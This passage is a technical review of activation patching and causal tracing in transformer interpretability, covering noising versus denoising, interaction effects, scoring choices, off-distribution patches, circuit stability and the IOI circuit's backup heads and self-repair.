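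Another example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows why a late component can look sufficient even though it depends on earlier ones. In a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Noising finds the head, the neuron and the word embeddings. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects the clean values of everything before it. Restoring the head alone has no effect, because the embedding of "Peace" is still corrupted.

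### The difference between them is an interaction

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the gap between the two measurements a name and a formula. Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect leaves

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a')$$

This is the interaction: the component's effect when the rest of the model is clean, minus its effect when the rest is corrupted. If the component makes the same difference in both settings, the interaction is zero and the two experiments agree. In general,

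$$\text{noising effect} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}, \qquad \text{denoising effect} = \text{PIE}$$

where PIE stands for pure indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call it pure because only the chosen component passes on anything from the clean prompt. In a transformer, information can always go around a component, since the residual stream carries earlier results past it and other heads in the same layer add their own. Denoising keeps this bypass at its corrupted value, whereas noising leaves it clean.

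The formula holds for both gates. For AND, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, and adding it to the pure effect of 0 gives the noising effect of 1. For OR, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and adding it to the pure effect of 1 gives the noising effect of 0. A positive interaction means that the component has a larger effect when the rest of the model is clean, and a negative interaction means that it has a smaller one.

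The total effect also splits into three parts:

$$\text{TE} = \text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT}$$

PDE, the pure direct effect, is the change in the output when everything except the component goes from corrupted to clean. The total effect is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 for AND, as in the example of the drug and the protein, and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for OR. Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects added up to the total, which means that the interaction was small.

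Denoising and noising are algebraically symmetric, so the word "pure" doesn't mean that denoising gives the true contribution of a component and that noising contaminates it. Swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" turns the noising experiment into the denoising experiment with its sign reversed. The labels make sense when one prompt is visibly damaged, but they are arbitrary for "The nurse said that" and "The man said that". A researcher who wants to know what the model relies on when it processes the clean prompt has good reason to use noising, because it keeps the rest of the model clean.

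Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend studying the interaction rather than trying to remove it. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that a quantity statisticians often treat as a nuisance can be clinically informative. An experimenter who already has the clean run, the corrupted run and one of the two patched runs needs only the other patched run to calculate the interaction.

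### A causal trace is a denoising experiment

The original causal trace adds noise to the subject and restores a clean state, so its indirect effect is the denoising effect, with the probability of the correct answer as $Y$. This is the pure indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write in their introduction that interaction "has been present in every activation patching study", but by their own result this is true only of noising. A causal trace leaves out the interaction, which causes a different problem.

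A trace can miss states that matter only in combination. In the early layers, attention has not yet combined the tokens of "Space Needle", so restoring the state over one token leaves the others noisy. If the model needs several of these tokens to identify the building, each state can have an indirect effect near zero even though the model can't answer without it. A near-zero indirect effect therefore doesn't show that the clean run made no use of that state. Restoring several states together can reveal such a combination, but only if the experimenter chooses the right group. Meng and colleagues restore windows of ten adjacent layers at a single token position, which would miss a combination that spans two tokens.

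Redundant parts produce the opposite error. In the OR circuit, A and B each have a denoising effect of 1, so their effects add up to twice the total effect. If restoring one state recovers 60 per cent of the total effect, we cannot conclude that everything else accounts for the other 40 per cent, or that the model would lose the answer without that state.

### Two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

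These papers use "natural indirect effect" for two different quantities. Vig and colleagues follow Pearl, who defines it with the treatment held at its reference value. This is the denoising effect when the corrupted prompt is the reference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who calls Pearl's quantity the pure indirect effect and reserves "natural indirect effect" for the version with the treatment switched on.

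| Experiment | Formula | Pearl's name | VanderWeele's name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denoising | $Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$ | Natural indirect effect | Pure indirect effect |
| Noising | $Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$ | Minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from $a$ to $a'$ | Natural indirect effect |

The natural indirect effect therefore contains an interaction as VanderWeele uses the term, but not as Pearl uses it. We use "denoising effect" and "noising effect" below to avoid this ambiguity.

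### When the interaction is large

The residual stream is a sum, so the chosen component and its bypass both affect later layers by adding to the same vector. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, $\delta_B$ the same change in the bypass, and $\Psi$ the function that turns the stream at that point into the final score. If the stream is $z'$ in the corrupted run, it is $z' + \delta_M$ after denoising, $z' + \delta_B$ after noising and $z' + \delta_M + \delta_B$ in the clean run.

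Suppose first that $\Psi$ is affine, so that $\Psi(z) = c + w^{\top}z$. Adding $\delta_M$ then changes the score by $w^{\top}\delta_M$ regardless of what else is in the stream. Noising and denoising therefore give the same number, and the interaction is zero however far apart the prompts are.

Now suppose that $\Psi$ is curved. The simplest case is a stream with a single number in it, which starts at 0, and a score of $\Psi(z) = z^2$. Denoising gives $\delta_M^2$. Noising gives $(\delta_M + \delta_B)^2 - \delta_B^2 = \delta_M^2 + 2\delta_M\delta_B$. The interaction is $2\delta_M\delta_B$, so halving both shifts cuts it to a quarter. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version:

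$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_{z \in P}\|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|$$

Here $P$ is the parallelogram with the four streams as its corners, $\nabla^2\Psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives (a measure of curvature), and $\bar{H}$ is its average over $P$. The inequality gives an upper bound, so two distant prompts can still have a small interaction if the function has little curvature between them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested six heads in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, gradually moving the patched activation from its clean value to its corrupted one, and found that the size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

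The choice of score also affects the result, because $\Psi$ includes the score. Probability is a nonlinear function of the logits, so a causal trace measured in probability can contain an interaction between components even when their contributions to the logits are additive.

Some popular test cases have almost no interaction. Tracr compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers already know the resulting model's mechanism. It stores each variable of the program in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. In 99 of 129 such programs from one benchmark, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component or pair of inputs. A patching method can do well on these models even if it can't handle interaction.

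### How far the two rankings disagree

Researchers mostly use patching to rank components, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked whether noising and denoising rank attention heads in the same order. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| Task and model | Difference between the two prompts | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
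| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias, GPT-2 small | The task from Vig and colleagues | 0.603 |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | The last two digits of a year become 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | New names, with none repeated | 0.509 |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium | New names, with none repeated | 0.15 |
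| Greater-than, GPT-2 XL | The last two digits of a year become 01 | 0.10 |

(In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.)

The two IOI results for GPT-2 small are the most informative, because the model and the task are the same and only the corrupted prompt differs. The correlation falls from 0.919 to 0.509, as expected from the theory. A correlation over all heads gives the many unimportant ones as much weight as the few important ones, and tiny differences can change the ranking of heads whose effects are near zero. But the disagreement on IOI also affects the top of the ranking, where the head that ranks first by denoising ranks only twelfth by noising.

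Vig and colleagues had already noted that direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect only when there is no interaction. They tested for this by comparing the two versions of the indirect effect for every head and every Winobias sentence. A straight-line fit had a slope of 1.04 and explained 78 per cent of the variance, so the two versions were close. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to the prompts. Replacing "she" with "he" moves the activations very little, so both shifts are small and the interaction must be small too. The result was sound for those sentences but did not show what would happen with prompts that differ more.

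That explanation may be incomplete, since their own correlation for gender bias is only 0.603. The two findings are compatible if the few heads with large effects agree well and the order of the rest is mostly noise. The experiments may also differ because Vig and colleagues intervened on attention weights and scored the result as a ratio of probabilities.

Closer prompts can also hide components, so choosing them doesn't fully solve the problem. When the two names in an IOI prompt are swapped, both versions still contain a repeated name. Heads that help detect the repetition then do much the same thing in both runs, so patching them has little effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that, with these prompts, the noising ranking would leave all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help with this detection, out of the top 26. One of those heads ranks second when the corrupted prompt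 has no repeated name.

All these comparisons use pairs of ordinary prompts. The heavy noise in a causal trace probably moves the activations further than changing a name does. A noising version of the 2022 experiment could therefore produce a noticeably different map of where GPT-2 XL handles a fact.

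## How much does the result depend on the design of the experiment?

Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject with noise, scored the answer by its probability, and restored MLPs ten layers at a time. All three choices had reasonable alternatives, and Zhang and Nanda ran the first systematic test of how much such choices affect the result. The original settings were still in use in 2026, when Park and Jo added noise of the same strength and restored ten layers at a time.

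### Noise or another landmark

Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They built 145 pairs of factual prompts, in which both prompts had the same number of tokens but different answers. They restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL at the last subject token, five adjacent layers at a time.

The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 when noise was added to the subject, but the peak was hardly visible when the subject was swapped for another, whether the effect was measured by probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with a swapped subject.

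Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that the noise results are illusory. They also found that noise doesn't always give the sharper peak. When they tested GPT-J on addition and subtraction, swapping in other numbers gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did, while the two methods nearly agreed for multiplication.

They also patched single attention heads in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, after corrupting the second "John" by either swapping in another name or adding noise. They counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they measured effects by probability, swapping the name found one of the three heads that copy the answer to the output and neither of the two that detect the repeated name. Adding noise found none of the copying heads and one of the detecting heads. All five heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had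 already described, so each method found real parts of it and missed others. In the greater-than task, the two methods also found mostly different heads, and those from the swapped prompts agreed better with earlier work.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model off distribution, into internal states that did not occur in training. On clean prompts, the copying heads give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. When "Mary" replaces the second "John", the heads show the same pattern but attend to "John" instead. Under noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

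The split alone is weak evidence, because a model that has lost the information about which name is repeated might well divide its attention. Zhang and Nanda got a result that is harder to explain that way when they restored the clean values of the earlier heads that steer the copying heads away from "John". This recovered the whole logit difference after a name swap (1.04 on a scale where 1 is full recovery), but only 0.49 after noise. Noise had apparently disrupted something else that the copying heads need.

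The result also depends on the strength of the noise. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than in the 2022 experiments, the model can still complete the prompt correctly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) varied the noise in GPT-2 small from 0.01 to 5 and found that the set of important connections changed with the noise level.

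### States the model never produces

A patched run can be unnatural even when the corrupted prompt is natural. If an experimenter copies one vector from an Eiffel Tower prompt into a Colosseum prompt, the vector is normal, but later layers receive it alongside vectors from the Colosseum prompt, a combination that ordinary input might never produce.

Patching only part of a vector can make the vector itself abnormal. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. They prove that some mix of coordinates from natural points will always fall outside the natural region, unless that region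 is a box lined up with the axes.

They then measured the problem in three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and distributed alignment search, which learns which directions in an activation to swap. In all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other. They didn't test the original causal trace, and for noise they rely on Zhang and Nanda's attention results.

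An unnatural state is harmless if nothing downstream responds to what is unnatural about it. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the patch adds an abnormal part $v$ for which $Wv = 0$. Then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

and the result is the same as without $v$. Grant and colleagues stress that harmlessness depends on the claim. A change that leaves the final answer alone could still alter an intermediate layer, which matters if the researcher is making a claim about that layer.

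The misleading case is one where the patch produces the expected answer by a route that the model never normally uses. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which a positive score means class A. One of its units computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The natural class A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). This unit's value is 0 for both, and other units produce the positive score. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives the patched activation (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit's value is then 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the other units are all at 0. The network switches to class A, as a researcher would have predicted, but only because of a unit whose value is 0 for every natural class A input.

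Such a patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same patched activation makes the network output class A when a separate context value is below 0.75, but a third class when the value is between 0.75 and 1. Without the patch, the network never outputs the third class in that range. Testing only with context values below 0.75 would not reveal this effect.

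Grant and colleagues address this by penalising unnatural states while training the method that decides what to swap. For each intervention, they average natural activations that have the intended properties and penalise the patched activation's distance from this average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without loss of accuracy. On synthetic data, a version of the penalty used alone cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to new classes. Grant and colleagues note that the penalty reduces all divergence, harmful or not, and can't guarantee that no hidden route remains. It also doesn't help with a plain causal trace, which copies whole vectors and has nothing to train.

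Experimenters can check how unusual the patched states are, but the checks need care. The *reward-lens* library measures how far each patched activation is from the mean of natural ones, relative to their spread, and by default flags distances above 2. If it applies that threshold to the raw distance, it will flag nearly everything, because in a space with $d$ dimensions a typical natural vector is about $\sqrt{d}$ from the mean by this measure. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patched activations in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals. This is weak evidence that the patched states were normal, because 95 per cent of pairs of natural activations at the same positions had a similarity of at least 0.997. The paper's better argument is that patches at different positions moved the activations about equally far from normal, but only those at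 one position changed the answer.

### Probability or logit difference

Two scores can rank the same components in opposite orders. Suppose the logits in a corrupted IOI run are 0 for "Mary", 0 for "John" and 2 for "the", and ignore all other tokens. Restoring component A adds 2 to the logits of both names. Restoring component B adds 1 to the logit of "Mary" and subtracts 1 from that of "John". The probability of "Mary" rises more with A (from 0.11 to 0.33) than with B (from 0.11 to 0.26), but the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" stays at 0 with A and rises to 2 with B.

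| | Probability of "Mary" | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupted run | 10.7% | 0 |
| A restored | 33.3% | 0 |
| B restored | 25.9% | 2 |

A matters more than B when measured by probability, but doesn't matter at all when measured by logit difference. Both scores are correct. They differ because A helps the model predict that a name comes next, while B helps it choose the right name.

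The change in a token's probability also depends heavily on its starting probability. Adding 2 to the token's logit raises its probability from 0.2 to about 1.5 per cent, or from 15 to about 57 per cent. A component with the same effect on the logits can therefore look negligible on one prompt and decisive on another.

This affects the main finding of the 2022 experiments. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of MLPs over all layers, and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens:

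| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

When the experiment corrupts the input with noise and measures logit difference, the last subject token no longer has the largest total effect. The totals include the early layers, so they don't contradict a peak in the middle layers at that token, but they make the token look less special.

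Another weakness of probability is that it can't fall below zero. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the right name. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted run, "Mary" had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. The cutoff for detection was a drop of 0.027, so they missed one of the two heads, which caused a drop of 0.022. They detected both using logit difference. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005, and they could detect neither head using probability.

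Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend logit difference, and Heimersheim and Nanda also trust it most, but it can give false positives. Suppose the logit for "Paris" is 4 higher than the logit for "Rome" in the clean run and 4 lower in the corrupted run. A patch that breaks the model, so that both logits drop to 0, moves the difference from −4 to 0. This counts as 50 per cent recovery, even though the model has no preference between the two cities. Checking the two logits separately would show that both had fallen.

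Dividing by the total effect can inflate the score when that effect is small. A recovery of 0.02 is 10 per cent of a total effect of 0.2, but 200 per cent of a total effect of 0.01. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traced the most extreme scores in its experiments to small denominators. On one prompt, the relative error of a circuit (a set of components and connections that carries out a behaviour) rose from 0.267 to around 80 as connections were added.

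The choice of score doesn't always matter. *Weight Patching* (2026) tested two scores in Llama-3.1-8B on an instruction-following task, one based on the whole output distribution and the other on similarity to an internal vector. The two scores produced nearly identical maps.

### Why ten layers together differ from ten layers apart

Meng and colleagues restored ten MLPs at once because restoring single ones had almost no effect. The effect of restoring ten together need not equal the sum of their separate effects on the answer's probability. Suppose the answer starts at a probability of 1 per cent and each of the ten MLPs adds 0.5 to its logit. Restoring one MLP raises the probability by about 0.6 percentage points, so the effects of ten separate restorations add up to about 6 points. Restoring all ten together adds 5 to the logit and raises the probability to 60 per cent.

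In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring neighbouring MLP layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each one alone. The peak for joint restoration was 1.40 times as high as the peak for the sums with windows of three layers, 1.75 times with five and 1.59 times with ten. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak at layer 15.

Joint restoration usually gave a peak at least 20 per cent higher across Zhang and Nanda's combinations of scores and corruption methods, so the curve of the probability function can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that the restored layers may also do something together that none of them can do alone, or that joint restoration may keep corrupted information out. When only one MLP is clean, its neighbours still respond to the noisy stream and may counteract its effect. Under either explanation, a peak in a ten-layer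 plot applies to the whole window, not to the layer at its centre. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

### Patching finds only what differs

The contrast between prompts determines what an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre, translating the prompt into Italian, or changing what the prompt asks for while keeping the landmark and language fixed. Comparing prompts that end with "the city of" and "the country of" shows where the model determines which fact about the landmark to give.

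Patching between two prompts doesn't detect a component that does the same thing on both, however important it is. For example, "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" both call for a country. Patching between them can show where the model distinguishes the two people, but not what makes it answer with a country.

Even small changes to the corrupted prompt can affect which heads causal tracing finds. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in IOI prompts, they missed most of the heads that copy the answer. When they instead corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", most combinations of method and score found all three copying heads, but none found the heads that steer them. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) says the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task", so it corrupts multiple-choice questions in two ways, changing either the letter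 of the right option or its content.

Results also depend on the design of the experiment when activations are replaced with fixed values. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), setting activations to zero tests for everything the IOI task needs, including whatever makes the model output a name. Setting them to their average over similar prompts keeps the general context, so it tests only for what determines which name the model chooses. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes how a benchmark can make results comparable by fixing one contrast for each prompt, but the results then apply to that contrast.

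Heimersheim and Nanda suggest exploring with narrow contrasts, which change one thing at a time, and confirming with broad ones that vary everything the proposed explanation covers.

### Other prompts and other samples

Asiaee treats a patching score as an average over a population of tests. To interpret the score, we need to know which prompts it covers and how much the effect varies among them.

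Méloux and colleagues used exact patching to measure how much the effect of a connection in GPT-2 small varies across prompts. For a typical connection, the standard deviation was about half the mean. That is not alarming in itself, because the standard error of the mean shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. With 100 independent prompts, it would be about 5 per cent of the mean.

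The bigger problems came from the fast approximations that researchers use on larger models, and from turning scores into a list of important connections. With a gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 random resamples of each dataset, found a circuit from each, and compared the circuits by their Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56, below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

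Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that the choice of approximation can matter more than the choice of task. Two approximations applied to the same task gave sets of components with an average overlap of 0.23, while one approximation applied to two different tasks gave an overlap of 0.56. The unit of analysis also mattered. Components that recurred in at least half of the prompts made up a median of 88.6 per cent of each prompt's set when the units were whole heads and MLPs, but only 3.9 per cent when they were single neurons.

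The evidence on rewording is mixed. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing, higher than for random resamples. But for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits had almost nothing in common. The results may differ partly because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the agreement task and compared circuits averaged over many prompts, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) used a method that doesn't involve patching and also found that IOI circuits fall into groups by prompt format. The groups depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 and on small changes of wording in Pythia, another family of models.

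Wu and colleagues infer that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the task can be phrased in endless ways. But circuits with different structures can still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits differed in structure, but each worked about as well on tokens of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. They didn't vary the sentence template, so their result doesn't refute Wu and colleagues, but it shows that low overlap between circuits doesn't establish that a model uses different mechanisms.

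Small samples also make results uncertain. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tests whether changing the last word of a line of verse changes the rhyme a model chooses for the next line. In the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the largest effect was 0.48, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.72. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each pair. Taking more samples from the same five pairs would do little to show how the effect varies between pairs.

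Choosing the strongest layer and then reporting its effect on the same prompts also tends to exaggerate the effect, because a layer can come out strongest partly by chance. Choosing the layer on one set of prompts and testing it on another avoids this. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses separate sets in this way for models that send each token through a few of many alternative MLPs, and repeats the test with looser rules for including facts. Only 15 of the 256 test cases in the repeat had been in the main set, and the new cases showed the same pattern.

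*In-Context Fixation* (2026) shows how much such a test depends on keeping the prompts used to choose the layers separate from the prompts used to test them. It searches 560 three-layer combinations in Pythia-1B for one that restores the model's normal answers when the prompt contains misleading examples. The average combination recovered 18 per cent of the effect. The chosen one recovered 95 to 104 per cent on three sets of new orderings of the examples, and 117 per cent on a fourth set that overlapped with the orderings used in the search.

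## Can single-component results be combined into an account of a circuit?

Patching experiments mostly change one component at a time, but the components of a circuit work together. The best-studied circuit in a language model is the one Wang and colleagues described for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. It involves 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Its gaps are well documented because other researchers have often used it to test their own methods.

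### A circuit of 26 heads

To complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", it is enough to list the names so far, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-2 small does roughly this, using seven classes of heads:

| Class | Heads | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal the repetition |
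| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copy to detect the same repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
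| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

(The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here "John".)

Patching whole heads would not have been enough to work this out, because a head's output can reach the answer by many routes. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which tests a single connection between a sender head and a receiver:

1. Run the original prompt and a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both.
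2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the altered prompt and every other head frozen at its original output. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it respond as usual.

Freezing the other heads in step 2 blocks every route that goes through a third head. The MLPs in between are not frozen, so a "direct" connection can still pass through them. The drop in the logit difference in step 3 measures how much the answer depends on that connection.

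Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, starting with path patching from each head to the final vector. Replacing L9H9 (head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero), L9H6 or L10H0 lowered the logit difference, while replacing L10H7 or L11H10 raised it. The first three heads attend mainly to "Mary". To check that these heads copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed each name through the heads' weights as if the head attended only to that name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

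They then took the queries of these name movers as the receiver and found the S-inhibition heads. Next, they took the values of the S-inhibition heads as the receiver and found the heads that detect the repetition.

The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in outputs from sentences where one or both signals were wrong. With both reversed, the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John". Over all six combinations they tested, the result was close to

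$$2.31 \times \text{position} + 0.99 \times \text{name}$$

where each signal counts as 1 if it is the original and −1 if it is reversed, and the name signal counts as 0 if it comes from an unrelated name. The average error was 7 per cent of the original logit difference. For these two signals, then, separate results combine by simple addition.

The account also predicts that repeating "Mary" should cause mistakes, because the model is supposed to discard whichever name occurs twice. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause raised the error rate from 0.7 to 23 per cent, while adding the same sentence about "John" lowered it to 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

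The circuit contains no MLPs. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model prefer the wrong name, an early example of components that are indispensable only as a group. The account therefore covers how attention heads move information between positions but leaves out something else the model needs.

### Heads that matter only when others are gone

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. To check that they had not missed any name movers, they removed all three known ones at once, replacing their outputs with averages over prompts with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They then repeated the path patching with the three heads still removed and, from the heads not in any other class, picked the eight with the largest direct effects on the answer.

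A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour and still be missing parts. If a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one of them, an explanation that mentions only one wrongly implies that the behaviour would stop if that one failed. Wang and colleagues therefore tested faithfulness and completeness separately.

The faithfulness test removed every head outside the circuit. The circuit alone kept 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference, a gap of 0.46. A simpler circuit, which left out the backup and negative heads despite their known effects, came closer to the full model, with a gap of only 0.1.

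To test whether the circuit was complete, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from it and from the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The circuit and the model did when the removed heads were random sets or whole classes. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the two logit differences diverge by as much as 3.09, close to the full model's average logit difference of 3.56. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

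In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues measured the redundancy on their own IOI prompts. Removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference by 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backups reduced it by 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup head can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant one if the experimenter only examines heads one at a time in the intact model. Removing either has no effect, and the two can have the same activations and gradients. They therefore measure each head's effect before and after removing the name movers, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was 40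 per cent, slightly worse than chance. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how badly the model is damaged, so someone has to identify the main heads before using the method.

### Repair, or a brake that comes off?

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports compensation similar to the IOI result in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, so the effect is not unique to one small model. Wang and colleagues had suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups. The Chinchilla-family model was trained without dropout, which shows that dropout is not necessary for the effect, although it may have contributed in GPT-2.

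McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, and compared the layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the answer's logit without passing through any later layer. The total effect is how much the logit falls when the layer's output is replaced and later layers can respond. If later layers only built on the missing output, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, but it was usually smaller. In the middle layers, changes in later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

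The 70 per cent includes two kinds of compensation. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more, which fits the name "Hydra", after the monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. Late MLPs, which tend to lower the score of the leading answer in this model, also lowered it less when an attention layer had stopped promoting that answer. At layer 23 of 32, this second effect accounted for almost all of the compensation.

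Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements to single heads and ordinary text in several model families. They defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair for many late heads, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a useful head improved the prediction.

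Some of this repair needs no response from any head or MLP. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the others usually makes the vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number $S'$, which enlarges everything that remains:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

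where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose that the token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. More than half of the loss has disappeared because of a 2 per cent change in scale. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 per cent of the self-repair they measured to this effect.

They thought that self-repair was too noisy to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it has one: the components that seem to compensate for a removed component were already counteracting it in the intact model, and they stop doing so when it is removed.

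An ordinary ablation can't distinguish a brake from a backup that switches on, because it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal gradually. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and in each model found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their values on a true statement to those on a matching false one, and measured the contributions of later parts of the network. A backup should do nothing until the signal gets weak enough to switch it on, whereas a brake should respond in proportion to the signal throughout.

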